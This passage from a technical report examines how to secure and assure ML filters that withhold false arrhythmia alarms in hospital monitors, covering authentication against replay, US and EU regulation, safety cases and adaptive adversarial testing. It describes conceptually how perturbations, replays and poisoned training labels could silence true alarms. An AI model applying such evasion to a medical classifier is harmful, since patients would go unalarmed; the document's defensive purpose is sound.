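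The standard does not specify whether a monitor needs such a fallback. *EN 60601-1-8:2007*, the European edition, leaves it to manufacturers and to the standards for particular kinds of equipment to specify which circumstances set off an alarm and whether a device must have an alarm system at all.

### When the system does not know

A monitor can also fail without warning if it treats missing data as a sign that the patient is well. Clifford and colleagues describe systems that fill a gap in the data by repeating the last value. This may help a nurse reading the screen, but Clifford and colleagues consider it unsuitable for data that feed an algorithm. If the last heart rate before a cable came loose was 80, an alarm program would keep receiving 80. They also found that bedside monitors generally calculate a signal quality score, but automated alert systems rarely use it.

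*EN 60601-1-8:2007* defines a category called the technical alarm, which concerns the equipment rather than the patient. Its examples include a disconnected sensor, a noisy signal and an algorithm that cannot classify the data. A designer can therefore treat low confidence as a technical alarm, so the system does not have to choose between "emergency" and "normal".

These alerts can quickly become too frequent. If a classifier is unsure about 1% of ten-second windows, it would raise about 86 alerts per patient per day. Alerting staff only when the uncertainty lasts 30 seconds would remove some of them, but many would remain because noise tends to come in long stretches. An attacker could also make the classifier unsure to wear down the staff. A sensible test from *A.1 General guidance* is that staff should be more likely to notice a problem and handle it correctly with the alarm signals than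 without them.

### Checking who sent the signal, and when

Authentication lets the receiver check that a signal came from the right device and that nobody changed it on the way. The patch and the server share a secret key. For each packet of data, the patch uses the key to calculate a short code, called a tag, and sends it with the data. The server repeats the calculation and rejects the packet if the tags differ. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid tag for altered data.

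A tag alone does not stop a replay, because an old packet still has a valid tag. The packet also needs a freshness check, such as a serial number that the tag covers. Suppose the invented patient's patches start at 8 p.m. and send one packet a second. At 3:10 a.m. the next packet should be number 25,801. An attacker who replays the signal from 9 p.m. sends packets numbered around 3,600, and the server rejects them as old. If the attacker changes the numbers, the tags no longer match.

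The server now has no usable signal, so it must raise a technical alarm. If it repeated the last normal reading instead, the attack would still succeed. Authentication can't stop an attacker from blocking the true signal, but with the alarm, staff know that the patient is unmonitored and can go to the bed. Ordinary radio dropouts would cause the same alarm, so the designer has to choose how many seconds of lost signal to tolerate.

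Serial numbers do not show how late a packet is. If an attacker held every packet for a minute and passed them on in order, the numbers would look correct, but data showing an emergency would reach the server a minute late. A time stamp covered by the same tag would show the delay if the clocks agreed. Clifford and colleagues found that intensive-care equipment often kept time on separate, unsynchronised clocks.

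The protection also begins only where the device calculates the tag.

| Where someone alters the signal | Does the server's check reveal it? |
|---|---|
| At the electrodes or in the wiring | No, because the device calculates a valid tag for the false values |
| In the software of the device that holds the key | No |
| On the network | Yes |
| In a gateway | Only if the gateway does not hold the key |

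Ugwuabonyi and Perkins assume that the attacker changes the data between the bedside sensor and the central station. Authentication tags calculated at the sensor should therefore expose every attack in their benchmark, including the joint replays that all seven detectors missed, as long as the attacker does not have the key.

Checking that packets are fresh, complete and correctly tagged does not protect against an attack on the wiring like that of Ono and colleagues. The packets would have passed these checks even though their contents were false. Only another measurement of the patient could reveal the error, such as a pulse reading from a different sensor or a nurse's check at the bedside.

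### When the alarm does not arrive

A correct alarm can still fail to reach the nurse. The 2020 amendment distinguishes two kinds of networked system. In a distributed alarm system, each part confirms that the alarm has reached the next, and a failed link must set off a technical alarm on all the relevant receivers. A system that cannot guarantee delivery, such as a one-way pager, must carry a warning that staff should not rely on it to receive alarms.

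A link failure must not disable anything except the remote functions. Some hospitals silence bedside monitors because the central station sounds the alarm instead. If a monitor with all its sound switched off loses its connection to the distributed alarm system, the amendment requires it to turn its sound back on. The amendment also suggests that equipment could respond to a link failure by sounding louder alarms or using a second communication route.

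These rules would have protected the invented patient if someone had cut the connection to the central station. They would not have helped against a replay, because the server never identified an alarm to deliver.

The alarm log has the same gap, because an alarm that an altered signal prevents leaves no entry. If a system keeps a log for staff, the amendment requires it to record every high-priority and medium-priority alarm, so an alarm that a filter lowers from high to medium still appears. A hospital's own log must include the same entries, and nobody may edit or delete them. If the system also stores the signal behind each entry, which the amendment recommends where feasible, the hospital can review the lowered alarms and count how many were true.

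## What do regulators and standards require?

Rules for medical alarms differ in legal force. Laws bind manufacturers, while guidance from a regulator describes one way to satisfy the law, and a manufacturer may choose another. Standards are voluntary unless a law adopts them. For example, ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems, became compulsory in the US under revised rules on 2 February 2026.

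### US law on connected devices

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since 29 March 2023, covers "cyber devices". These contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The agency reads this broadly in the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026): a device with Bluetooth or even a USB port counts as able to connect, whether or not its maker intended it to. A maker that applies to sell such a device must:

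- submit a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- release updates on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks
- list every software component, including free and purchased ones.

These duties begin when a manufacturer submits an application, so they do not cover an older monitor, such as the one in McAfee's demonstration, unless its manufacturer applies to change it.

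### What the FDA recommends

Section 524B contains nothing specific about classifiers or alarms, so the detail comes from guidance. In its current cybersecurity guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, the FDA advises device makers to treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an attacker can alter, drop and replay data packets. These assumptions cover both of McAfee's attacks and the replays in the benchmark by Ugwuabonyi and Perkins.

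The FDA also recommends analyzing the security of every function through which an attack could affect safety, including alarms. It recommends another analysis for attacks that affect many patients at once. Its example is a set of bedside monitors that all restart together, leaving the hospital without enough staff to watch every patient.

This guidance is not binding, but it can still determine whether a product reaches the market. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly identified threat. The agency may ask for more data and, if the maker's response is inadequate, would probably reject the claim of equivalence, because staff depend on accurate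 alarms.

The FDA issued a separate draft guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. It supplements the general cybersecurity guidance, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the risks that makers of cyber devices should address: model evasion (the use of crafted inputs to make a classifier answer wrongly), data poisoning, model theft, data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift.

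The draft was still not final in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had placed it on the B-list, which is for documents the agency finishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal year 2027. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a US senator has released draft legislation that would give the FDA new authority over AI.

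FDA reviewers are apparently asking about AI security before the final text is out. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including some with only a USB port. This is the law firm's impression from the submissions it sees. It mentions questions about data control, poisoning and access to personal data, but not evasion.

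### When the maker retrains the classifier

An alarm classifier may need retraining as monitors and patients change. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker retrain it without a new application each time. The FDA authorises specified future changes as part of the original application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The plan describes the changes, sets out how the maker will make and test them, and assesses their effects. The FDA first issued its guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024 and released the current version on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025).

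A plan for a ventricular tachycardia filter might allow yearly retraining on newly labelled alarms from the same monitors. The maker could release the new version only if it kept at least 95% of true alarms in a test set not used for training. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) states that some changes still require a new submission. Extending the filter to asystole would probably require one, because the original tests covered a different alarm.

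Retraining can also change how easily a perturbation misleads the classifier. In Jia and Liao's *CPR* experiments, adversarial training made a network more resistant to attack but barely changed its score on unaltered recordings. Retraining could presumably make a network less resistant with just as little change in that score, so a plan that tests only unaltered signals would miss the problem.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance makes such an omission easier. When a modified device does need a new submission, the guidance asks for less security documentation if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, as with a new algorithm that keeps the same software structure and connections. Asking for less makes sense for flaws like Contec's, which don't involve a classifier's weights, but is doubtful for evasion. The FDA also says it will consider known security concerns whatever the change.

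### Why likelihood is hard to state

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, asks makers to judge each risk by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. The likelihood has two parts:

Probability of harm = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose a loose electrode hides a true alarm once in 10,000 days of monitoring, and one such event in 50 injures the patient. The harm then occurs once in 500,000 days. The manufacturer can check both numbers against service records and clinical data.

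Neither probability is stable when the cause is a deliberate attack. The FDA's cybersecurity alerts involve no known injuries, so an estimate from past data would put P₁ close to zero. But P₁ could rise suddenly if someone published a working attack. An attacker can also raise P₂ by choosing a moment when the patient is most vulnerable.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance describes a software fault that may appear so rarely in normal use that the manufacturer reasonably accepts it, but that an attacker who finds it can trigger continuously. The agency concludes that manufacturers cannot quantify the likelihood of an attack from historical data or modelling. It recommends that they instead assess exploitability, meaning how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness.

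Access and skill both affect exploitability, so the Contec message flaw would rate higher than the wiring attack by Ono and colleagues. Manufacturers may also assume the worst case. The FDA expects exploitability to increase as a device ages, since attackers may eventually learn to do what a hired tester can do today.

AAMI SW96, a standard from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards body, sets out how to manage these risks. It applies the framework of ISO 14971 to security over a product's whole life. A companion report, AAMI TIR57, explains how the security assessment and the ordinary safety assessment should inform each other. The FDA recommends doing both assessments because a measure that reduces one kind of risk can increase the other. For example, a password on a monitor may stop an intruder from changing the alarm limits but also delay a nurse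 in an emergency.

Exploitability indicates how hard an attack would be but not how many attacks to expect, so a maker can't multiply it by severity to estimate deaths. Two makers could also rate the same vulnerability differently. Exploitability is still more useful than a probability of nearly zero, which would justify doing nothing.

### Fifteen machine-learning threats

SW96 covers device security in general. AAMI CR515:2025, a report on devices that use machine learning, supplements it with 15 types of threat, from training to everyday use. The report is voluntary, but the FDA recognises it. The left-hand column below lists five examples from Hogan Lovells, and the right-hand column applies each to an alarm filter.

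| Threat | What it could mean for an alarm filter |
|---|---|
| Data and model poisoning | Someone relabels true alarms as false in the training data, and the filter learns to silence them |
| Adversarial evasion | A computed change to the ECG makes the filter judge a true alarm false |
| Model inversion and membership inference | Someone works out from the filter's answers whose recordings the maker used for training |
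| Output integrity attacks | Someone changes "true alarm" to "false alarm" after the classifier has answered |
| AI supply chain attacks | A software library that the maker relies on contains tampered code |

A replay is not clearly a form of evasion, because the filter classifies the replayed signal correctly. A maker that considered only machine-learning threats could therefore miss replay, the hardest attack to detect in the benchmark, although the FDA's general guidance covers it.

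### European Union

An alarm classifier sold in the European Union must satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. The regulation requires patient monitors to have suitable alarms for situations that could lead to death or severe deterioration in the patient's health. It also requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software and to specify protection against unauthorised access.

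The AI Act will add requirements for "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device rules require a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, to examine the device. An alarm filter would almost certainly qualify, because software that monitors vital signs needs such an assessment. This software belongs in a stricter class if changes in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger.

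A 2026 amendment to the AI Act exempts some AI functions that serve convenience, but an alarm filter would probably not qualify, even if its maker argued that it only makes the ward quieter. In the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a safety component includes any part whose failure endangers people's health, and a filter that silences a true alarm endangers the patient's health.

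Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses altered signals more directly than any US law. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs. Where appropriate, makers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. This second requirement plainly covers adversarial perturbations. Replays arguably fall under the broader duty to protect outputs, although courts have not yet decided this.

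The European Union's rules for AI in medical devices were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market. A filter on sale before the new date would generally come under the rules only if its design later changed significantly.

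Makers still lack a technical standard for Article 15. A product that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally adopted for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

The EU may also reduce the requirements themselves. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers need not meet some AI Act requirements separately. It must do this without lowering overall protection. A proposal from December 2025 would go further and make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

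The AI Act's approach to retraining resembles the US system's. A change that the maker planned in the original assessment does not count as a "substantial modification". The Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a maker faces the same difficulty with deliberate attacks as under ISO 14971.

### What the maker of one alarm filter must document

A manufacturer might, for example, want to sell an alarm filter in the United States and the European Union. The filter runs on a hospital server, reads the ECG and PPG from bedside monitors, and withholds ventricular tachycardia alarms that it classifies as false.

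| What the maker documents | Example for this filter | Source and force |
|---|---|---|
| Software components | The library that runs the neural network | Section 524B: binding |
| Vulnerability and update plan | How soon hospitals receive a fix if an attacker can change the filter's input | Section 524B: binding |
| Threat model | An attacker on the network replays the ECG and PPG together | FDA cybersecurity guidance: non-binding |
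| Security of the alarm function | What the filter does if a signal arrives late or fails authentication | FDA cybersecurity guidance: non-binding |
| Classifier description | How the maker chose the threshold for withholding an alarm | FDA AI draft: non-binding and not final |
| Safety risks | A patient in ventricular tachycardia gets no alarm | ISO 14971: voluntary |
| Security risks | How readily someone could reach the server | AAMI SW96: voluntary |
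| Machine-learning threats | A perturbation makes a true alarm look false | AAMI CR515: voluntary |
| Accuracy and resistance to manipulated inputs | The share of true alarms kept, and the measures against evasion | AI Act: binding from 2 August 2028 |

ISO 14971 is voluntary, but US quality rules and EU device law both require risk management. A manufacturer that did not follow the standard would have to show that another method worked equally well.

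The FDA's AI draft covers the classifier in the most detail. In it, the FDA asks makers to explain how they set thresholds, whether they calibrated the output and how the device checks the quality of incoming signals. Makers should keep test data away from the developers and generally take it from different hospitals than the training data. Three geographically diverse US sites may be enough. A maker that trained its filter on VTaC alarms would normally need to test it on alarms from other hospitals.

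Under the draft, a maker would also explain how clinicians decided which test cases were positive, including whether they worked independently and how often they disagreed. These details matter a great deal for this filter because experts often disagree about ventricular tachycardia alarms. A maker that left out disputed alarms, as VTaC does, would have to justify testing its filter on the easier ones.

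### No numerical limit on silenced alarms

None of these laws, guidance documents or standards sets a maximum share of true alarms that a filter may silence, with or without an attacker. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer defines acceptable risk. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. In a 510(k) review, the FDA compares the product with one already on sale, so the older product's performance can serve as an informal minimum, but a new kind of filter might have no close equivalent.

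A fixed limit would make products easier to compare, but it would be hard to set well. A 5% limit would give the same weight to a six-beat run that ends by itself as to an episode that lasts until the patient's heart stops. A manufacturer could also meet it by choosing easy test alarms. Separate limits for particular alarm types and episode lengths would avoid the first problem but require many more recordings of the rare, long episodes.

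Without a limit on the share of true alarms a filter may silence, a filter that silences 4% and one that silences 8% could both reach the market if their makers persuaded the regulator that the benefits outweighed the risk. From August 2028, the AI Act will require makers to declare accuracy in the instructions for use, which should help European hospitals compare filters. But accuracy measured only on unaltered signals would not show hospitals which filter is easier to mislead.

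## What evidence would justify trusting such an alarm?

No rule limits the share of true alarms a filter may silence, so the filter's maker has to argue that it is safe enough. In a safety case, the maker makes this argument by stating a claim about the system in a particular setting, splitting it into smaller claims, and backing each with evidence that outsiders can check.

### A method from the University of York

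Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, explain how to build a safety case while developing a machine-learning component. Their method, AMLAS, has six stages:

1. Decide what the component must do for the whole system to be safe.
2. Turn this into requirements that testers can measure.
3. Collect and check the data.
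4. Train the model.
5. Verify the model on data the developers have not seen.
6. Install the model in the system and test the two together.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

The published safety case most like one for an alarm filter is *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023). It starts from two hazards, that emergency services miss a fire or go to one that does not exist. The system must identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captures and raise no more false alerts than an existing service, which averaged 52 a month. A filter's maker could set requirements in the same form but should not simply copy the 95%, because a later satellite pass may reveal a missed fire, while a patient may get only one alarm.

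*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to a program that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. The researchers defined four dangerous choices, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure, and retrained the program with a penalty for each. Over 984,269 decision points, the program's dangerous choices fell from 20,079 to 18,929, while human clinicians made 21,489. The researchers used only genuine data and call their approach "necessary but not sufficient".

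In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) present a safety assurance case for an artificial pancreas. They argue that the insulin controller is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate, and argue separately that the predictions are accurate. But they leave the claim about deployment undeveloped and assume that someone else has adequately examined the sensors, which is where a forged glucose reading would enter the system.

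AMLAS also covers only the machine-learning component. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say that makers need to combine it with guidance on the wider system. For an alarm, that system includes the electrodes, the network and the nurse.

### A worked case for a ventricular tachycardia filter

The filter in this example runs on a hospital server, reads the ECG and PPG from bedside monitors, and withholds ventricular tachycardia alarms that it classifies as false. Its maker's main claim is that no plausible alteration of one signal will silence a true alarm without triggering another alert.

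The wording needs definitions, or the maker could later choose whichever meaning the filter satisfies. "Plausible" covers everything in a written threat model. "One signal" means the ECG or the PPG, but not both. "Another alert" means a sound that reaches staff within ten seconds of when the true alarm was due, so a log entry does not count.

To have a chance of meeting the claim, the system withholds an alarm only if both signals give positive evidence that the patient is safe. It authenticates every packet of data and raises a technical alarm if a signal is missing, late or altered on the way. A separate alarm sounds if the PPG shows no pulse.

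| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers every point where someone could alter one signal | A map of the signal's route from skin to nurse, reviewed by outside security testers | One gateway carries both signals |
| The filter keeps true alarms when nobody alters the signal | Results from hospitals that supplied no training data, split by length of episode | The test contains few long episodes |
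| The server detects changes made on the network | Tests with changed, delayed, missing and replayed packets | The attacker has the secret key |
| If someone alters one signal at the sensor, the other still triggers an alert | Altered recordings played through the complete system | The patient still has a pulse |
| Staff hear the alert and act on it | Timed exercises on a simulated ward | Staff have learned to ignore technical alarms |
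| The other claims stay true after release | Repeated tests and monitoring | An update changes the filter's weak points |

The claim about alterations at the sensor is the weakest. If someone feeds a normal rhythm into the ECG electrodes during tachycardia, the bedside monitor raises no alarm, so the filter has nothing to pass on. Authentication cannot detect this. The PPG alarm will sound if the tachycardia has stopped the patient's pulse, but if the patient still has a pulse, the PPG may look normal, and then no alarm sounds.

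Comparing the two heart rates would catch some of these cases, such as a pulse of 150 beats a minute alongside an ECG that shows 80. But a tachycardia of 105 beats a minute is close to a slightly fast normal rhythm, and the benchmark's check of ECG against PPG did little better than chance on short replays.

The maker therefore can't support the top claim as written. It could limit the claim to ventricular tachycardia without a pulse, which is the more urgent emergency, and state that the system may miss ventricular tachycardia with a pulse. Or it could add a second ECG with its own electrodes and its own route to the alarm, which would cost more and be less comfortable for the patient.

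The claim about staff needs its own evidence. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* points out that safety cases built around the AI function do not fully cover how clinicians work with it. One model for gathering this evidence is the protocol in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, in which researchers plan to measure time to recognition and time to action in a simulation, without connecting the AI to live ambulance operations.

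### Testing the complete monitor

The maker should write the threat model before running the tests, because otherwise it could leave out attacks that the filter had failed to handle. The threat model might specify an attacker who has a copy of the filter and an hour of the patient's earlier signal, and who can alter the ECG for ten minutes.

Testers then play each recording through the complete equipment, once unaltered and once altered. To test an alteration at the sensor, they use a simulator to feed the voltages into the monitor's electrode sockets. To test one on the network, they change the data as it passes between the monitor and the server.

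Testing the classifier alone can overstate or understate the risk. Ono and colleagues' perturbations worked far less often on a live signal than in simulation, while a test of the ECG classifier alone would miss every alarm that an altered PPG suppresses. The installed software may also differ from the laboratory version. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a lightweight software library that stores a network's weights at lower precision, and they recommend repeating the verification on the hardware that will run the model.

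For each true alarm, the testers record whether it sounded on time, sounded late, was replaced by a technical alarm or disappeared without an alert. They report these results separately for each type of alarm and length of episode. Suppose a test contains 900 short runs of ventricular tachycardia that end by themselves and 100 long episodes. If the alterations silence none of the short runs and 40 of the long episodes, the system keeps 96% of all alarms but only 60% of those most likely to matter. England's National Health Service similarly warns in *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* that a high score can hide poor performance on rare conditions.

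Next, the testers adapt to the defences, unlike the simulated attackers in the studies by Elnawawy and colleagues and by Ugwuabonyi and Perkins. They know the filter, its thresholds and any detector used with it, and they keep revising the altered signal in response to the filter's and detector's outputs. The testers should not be the people who built the defence. AMLAS requires verification to be sufficiently independent of development, which for critical models can mean using a separate team or organisation.

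AMLAS contains little about attackers. Paterson and colleagues recommend gathering test data with an "adversarial mindset", but they mean realistic cases likely to cause trouble, such as fog in front of a car's camera. Under the 2021 guidance, makers should log erroneous inputs, including those due to adversarial behaviour, but it does not explain how to search for them. It also warns against relying on mathematical proofs of robustness. A proof that a network tolerates a change of 0.06 in each pixel of one image reveals little about how well it works in rain.

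After every update, the maker repeats the tests, including the adaptive search. Replaying the alterations that misled the old version is not enough. They may fail simply because the model's weights have changed, even though a new search would find others that work.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the testers run n independent trials and no alarm disappears. The true suppression rate p could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a run of n successes would happen only 5% of the time:

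(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Drug researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no case of a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% limit.

| Independent trials, no alarm suppressed | 95% upper limit | 99% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
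| 47 | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% |

The first row uses the 47 alarms that the agreement monitor sounded in the benchmark by Ugwuabonyi and Perkins. Even if no attack had suppressed an alarm, 47 alarms would have been too few to show that the suppression rate was below 6%. One suppressed alarm in 300 trials raises the 95% upper limit on the suppression rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. The testers would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring the limit back to 1%.

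Independence is hard to achieve. If 300 alarms come from 60 patients and all of a patient's alarms tend to succeed or fail together, the test is equivalent to only about 60 independent trials, and the limit is 5%. For the same reason, making ten altered copies of each recording does not help much.

The rule also applies separately to each group of patients or alarms. If long episodes are as rare as they were in San Francisco (12 of 168 true alarms), a test would need about 4,200 true alarms to include 300 long episodes, and VTaC contains about 1,440 true alarms.

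All these limits assume that future cases resemble a random draw from the tested ones. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary interference, but not for an attacker who searches for signals that the alarm misclassifies.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 possible alterations silences a particular alarm. A test of 300 random alterations would have a 74% chance of finding none that work, and the maker would then correctly report that at most 1% of random alterations silence the alarm. But an attacker with a copy of the filter could try 3,000 alterations in private, with a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If the attacker then used only that one on the ward, it would silence the alarm almost every time, even though the filter resists 99.9% of possible alterations.

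Testers can partly address this problem by counting alarms instead of alterations. For each of 300 true alarms, they search for an alteration that suppresses it, up to a fixed number of attempts such as 1,000, and count the alarm as suppressed if any attempt works. If the search fails on all 300, they can be 95% confident that it would succeed on less than about 1% of similar alarms. The result doesn't extend to an attacker with a better method or more attempts.

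### Should makers test for attacks when noise is the bigger problem?

The argument against requiring evidence about attacks is that a maker with a limited budget might save more lives by improving the filter on noisy signals than by defending it against attacks. Even without an attacker, the best real-time filter in the earlier comparison silences about one true alarm in 24. A group of hospitals with 1,000 true alarms a year would lose about 42 of them. An attack that silenced 40% of alarms would have to coincide with 105 true alarms to silence as many, and the FDA knows of no such attack on patients.

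*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of adverse events with machine-learning devices in which over 80% of the reports involved missing or wrong input data.

Mitra and colleagues want manufacturers to test devices for vulnerability to attacks before selling them. They examined 15 authorised devices, including one that detects arrhythmias, and judged 11 vulnerable to false data injection. They based this on known weaknesses in the devices and the equipment around them, not on attacks they had carried out. For over 65% of authorised machine-learning devices, the manufacturers' public summaries described no security assessment or an inadequate one. Summaries can omit work the manufacturer did, so the share of devices that lacked an adequate assessment may be lower.

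The absence of known attacks is also weak evidence that none has happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a study finds no harm. When no attacks have been found, dividing three by the number of monitored patients can give an upper limit on the attack rate, but only if the records would have revealed an altered signal.

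A frozen reading, a late packet or a missing PPG can come from a fault or an attacker. The alarm should respond safely either way, so every filter maker has good reason to test for these problems. Adaptive searches cost more and mainly address attackers, so they are most worthwhile if someone could reach the signal over a network or if many beds depend on the same filter.

### Checking the alarm after release

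Nobody can reconstruct a suspicious event without the raw signal. Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle to keeping it. At two bytes per value, the ECG leads that the San Francisco monitors recorded would take up about 290 megabytes per bed per day, or 0.7 terabytes a month for all 77 beds. Patient privacy is a more serious obstacle, because an ECG can identify a person.

The hospital should keep one copy of the ECG from the bedside monitor and another from the server. A difference between them would reveal a change on the network, which the server's copy alone would not show. If someone altered the ECG at the electrodes, both copies would be wrong, and investigators would need the PPG or another signal. They would also need to know which version of the filter was running and what probability it had reported.

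A sudden drop in alarms can reveal a widespread fault. If a ward normally has 20 ventricular tachycardia alarms a day and they occur independently, eight or fewer would occur by chance on about one day in 480. Monitoring the daily count might have caught something like the Philips fault much sooner. It is poor at detecting an attack on a single patient. If such an attack lowered the daily average from 20 to 19, the drop would take about 80 days to stand out from ordinary variation.

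A more direct test is to have clinicians review a random sample of the alarms that the filter withheld. If they review 300 and find no true alarm, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% for the share of withheld alarms that were true. They should use the bedside copy of the signal, because an altered copy could mislead them as well as the filter.

Staff should report when an alarm is suspiciously silent, even if they can't tell a fault from an attack. These reports help investigators find a cause, but they can't show how often such events happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported. Pooling data across hospitals can reveal patterns that one hospital would miss. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a programme, ACR Assess-AI, that monitors medical imaging AI at multiple sites after installation.

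Monitoring can also uncover hazards that the original safety case left out. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis that correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. This discovery led the developers to revise their hazard analysis when the system was already in clinical use.

The NHS guidance recommends agreeing in advance how the maker and the hospital will divide the monitoring, and asking for clear evidence if a maker says it can do the job without the hospital. A hospital can run several checks itself on a spare monitor:

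- play a simulated ventricular tachycardia and time how long the alarm takes to reach a nurse
- disconnect the network and confirm that the bedside alarm still sounds
- remove the finger clip and confirm that the filter stops withholding alarms
- compare the clocks on the monitor and the server
- repeat these checks after each software update.

A hospital can run these checks without a security specialist or a copy of the classifier. The checks would not show whether a computed perturbation can mislead the filter, so the hospital also has to ask the maker for its adaptive test results, broken down by type of alarm.
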